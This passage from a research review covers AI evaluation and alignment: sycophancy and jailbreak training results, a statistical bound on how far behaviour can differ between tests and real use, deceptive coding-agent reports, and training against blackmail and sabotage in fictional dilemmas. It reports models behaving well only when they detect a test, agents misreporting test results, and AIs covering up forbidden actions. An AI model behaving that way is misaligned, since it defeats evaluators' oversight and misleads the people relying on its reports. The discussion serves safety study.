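| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the ordinary questions changed little, falling by at most about 2.5 points, after training on activations. But the models' answers still depended on the user's opinion. After training on answers, Gemini chose the suggested option 10.8% of the time. Without any suggestion, it was wrong on 10.9% of questions. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose any particular one only about 4% of the time.

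Another experiment came closer to a structural fix. The team ran Gemma 2 2B on the prompt without the opinion, saved its activations, and copied them over the activations for the prompt with the opinion. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggestion from 49% to 86%, and 86% is about what its ordinary mistakes would produce. But the method requires a version of the prompt without the opinion, and a developer who has that version can give it to the model directly.

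Irpan and colleagues also trained models to ignore jailbreaks, such as a request to play a character who never refuses. On one set of harmful requests, training on answers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. On one test, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers think that adding examples of such requests to the training data would reduce these refusals. They also warn that a model may learn to ignore too much, and that if it gives a harmful answer to the original prompt, the training will teach it to give that answer to the jailbreak version too.

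### Behaving differently in tests and in use

A model might behave well only when it detects a test. This misbehavior also meets the criterion, because the forbidden dependence is between whether the model is being tested and what it does. If inputs had exactly the same distribution in tests and in use, no model could use them to tell the two apart, so its overall behavior would be the same in both.

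Distributions that are only close still give a limit. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, as *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines it. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of an input x in tests and in use, and let b(x) be the chance that the model misbehaves on x. The rates of misbehavior then differ by

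Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) × b(x), summed over every x.

Since b(x) is between 0 and 1, the sum is largest, and equals d, when the model always misbehaves on inputs that are more common in use than in testing and never on the others. The rate of any behavior can therefore differ by at most d between testing and use. This holds for any weights, even ones that make the model check whether it is being tested, as long as x includes everything the model receives.

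If d is 0.02, the failure rates in tests and in use can differ by up to 2 percentage points. If a system passes all 10,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in tests is at most about 0.03%, but its failure rate in use could still be as high as about 2.03%, or 20,300 failures in a million uses. More tests could lower that limit only to 2%, because the rest comes from the difference between the two distributions.

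Even a d of 0.02 is hard to achieve. If a single input is equally likely to come from a test or from use, an observer can guess which with at most (1 + d)/2 accuracy, or 51% when d is 0.02. If any classifier reaches 80%, d must be at least 0.6. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites a study by Needham and colleagues in which language models told the two apart well above chance, even without explicit markers. The best model still did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

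Agents make the problem harder because during a long task they may read hundreds of files, dates, error messages and replies, each of which can differ slightly between a test and real use. If each is a yes-or-no clue, independent of the others, that is "yes" 51% of the time in real use and 49% of the time in tests, then d is 0.02 for one clue, about 0.16 for 100 clues and about 0.47 for 1,000.

Safety tests also differ from ordinary use on purpose. To find out whether an agent would blackmail someone, an evaluator has to build a situation that encourages blackmail. Such situations are rare in real work, so it is hard to collect the similar cases needed for comparison.

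The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes an attempt to measure differences between tests and real work, using records of the UK AI Security Institute's use of Claude Code, a coding agent. It separates clues in the task from clues in the environment, such as files and tools. If tests and real work contain the same mix of tasks, a strange task makes the agent equally suspicious of being tested in both, so the test remains representative. Matching the tasks doesn't correct for clues in the environment.

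An evaluator can't simply measure d from samples either. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates it by sorting tasks into categories chosen in advance and comparing each category's share in tests and in use. This estimate misses differences within a category. If half the tasks are coding tasks in both settings but every test uses an invented company, the estimate can be zero even though an agent that recognizes the invented names can identify every test.

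Some developers look instead at what the model writes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar, except in jailbreak tests. The report notes that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found such cases by translating Claude Opus 4.6's activations into text during an audit described on its Transformer Circuits Thread.

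A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post, describes how researchers subtracted a direction linked to awareness of tests from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to 8%, although the edit may have affected more than its awareness of tests.

Santos-Grueiro tried to train models not to represent which setting they were in. The method is a form of adversarial training that targets the setting instead of a protected attribute. It reduced sycophancy, leaks of private data and deliberately planted bad behavior without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. But in some cases the bad behavior stopped even though the setting was still detectable, and in others the behavior returned when the training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method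 makes such behavior harder to learn but can't guarantee its absence.

One way to make d zero is to audit real use, picking cases at random after the model has acted. The audited cases then have the same distribution as the rest, so the model has no clue to detect. The auditors learn how often the model misbehaves, as long as they can recognize misbehavior, but the harm may already have happened by then.

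### Deception

Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something that the deceiver believes is false. An engineer can't look up a language model's beliefs or intentions in a data field, as they could an applicant's group.

You can't tell from an agent's words alone whether it is deceiving anyone. Suppose a coding agent reports, "The tests passed." This is true if they passed, a mistake if the agent misread the results, and a lie if it knows they failed. The agent can also mislead with a true statement, such as "I ran all the tests," while leaving out that half failed.

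Invariance is also the wrong requirement for honesty, because it keeps the output fixed when an honest report would have to change with the facts known to the agent. A model that always answers "I don't know" satisfies every invariance but isn't honest when it does know. A designer could instead require that a report not depend on what the model would gain if the user believed it. This is the right kind of requirement, but to enforce it the designer would have to find that expected gain among the model's activations and separate it from everything the report may legitimately use. No known method can guarantee this.

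Causal influence diagrams don't yet solve the problem. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried to define intention with such diagrams in 2015, but Everitt and colleagues say the definition was not properly formalized. Even with an exact definition, a designer would still have to find out which numbers inside a trained network represent an intention.

A design can still rule out specific lies. If ordinary code copies the test results straight to the user, the agent can't change them, though it can still write a misleading explanation underneath. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also catch some deception, but only when the model writes down enough of that reasoning.

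### Training for good behavior in general

For behaviors like deception, developers have to rely mostly on training, and the main question is whether that training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, on different sets of examples.

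| Training examples | Tokens | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| It declines and reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| It advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last set worked as well as the one before it, even though it had about 1/28 as much text and looked much less like the test. In its examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools. The model trained on this set also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the team skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's statement of its values more closely.

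Training on documents about those values and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In one experiment, it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training directly on situations like those in the blackmail test made the test's results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

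The evidence on deception is more direct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures, including on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in larger models. Public benchmarks already measure these failures, so the results may not extend to deception that nobody knows how to test for.

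How alignment training carries over to new situations can also depend on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values in new situations.

Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

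The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over well and some did not, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment (2026)*, also by Santos-Grueiro, argues formally for the general point that if a model can detect tests, good results can't show whether it always behaves well or only when tested. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to follow the rules perfectly when the prompt clearly signaled a test, but less reliably when the signal was only implicit.

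### When invariances conflict

A developer may want several invariances at once. Besides fairness, Binkyte and colleagues consider privacy and robustness. Privacy requires a model's behavior to stay stable when one person's data enters or leaves the training set, and robustness requires it to stay stable when the model is used in a new setting. Explainability requires a model to ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones in a way that people can understand.

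Fairness, privacy and robustness conflict only when a model also has to be useful, because a model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies all three. For example, suppose a hospital protects privacy by adding noise that typically changes the number of ill patients in each group by about 10. This shifts the estimated rate of illness by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000 but by 10 points in a group of 100, so the privacy protection makes predictions worse for the smaller group.

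Binkyte and colleagues argue that causal models can resolve or soften such conflicts, because they let a developer block some causal paths and keep others. In their simulation, age affects a patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days through laboratory results, through the type of insurance, and directly. The model may use only the path through laboratory results. Each hospital's measurements also contain patterns that help prediction there but not elsewhere.

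Adding noise to every input reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance from the other inputs. Removing age and penalizing any remaining dependence on it also weakened age's legitimate influence through laboratory results. A model that used the causal diagram to drop the forbidden and unstable inputs did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. Another method used only partial causal knowledge, altered the insurance data and trained on data from several hospitals. It did better than the causal-diagram model at a hospital neither had seen.

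This is weak evidence for the general claim. The researchers generated the data from the same diagram they gave the best model. They also measured fairness as low sensitivity to insurance, so a model that never receives the insurance type is bound to score well. They call the simulation a proof of concept and acknowledge that a wrong diagram can lead a developer to enforce the wrong invariances.

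Some conflicts would remain even with a perfect causal diagram. When a disease is more common in one group, a model that flags the same share of each group must still make errors. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some tensions can't be resolved and that others come from disagreements about values. The bank might learn from a causal diagram why postal area predicts repayment, but the bank or lawmakers would still have to decide whether using postal area is fair.
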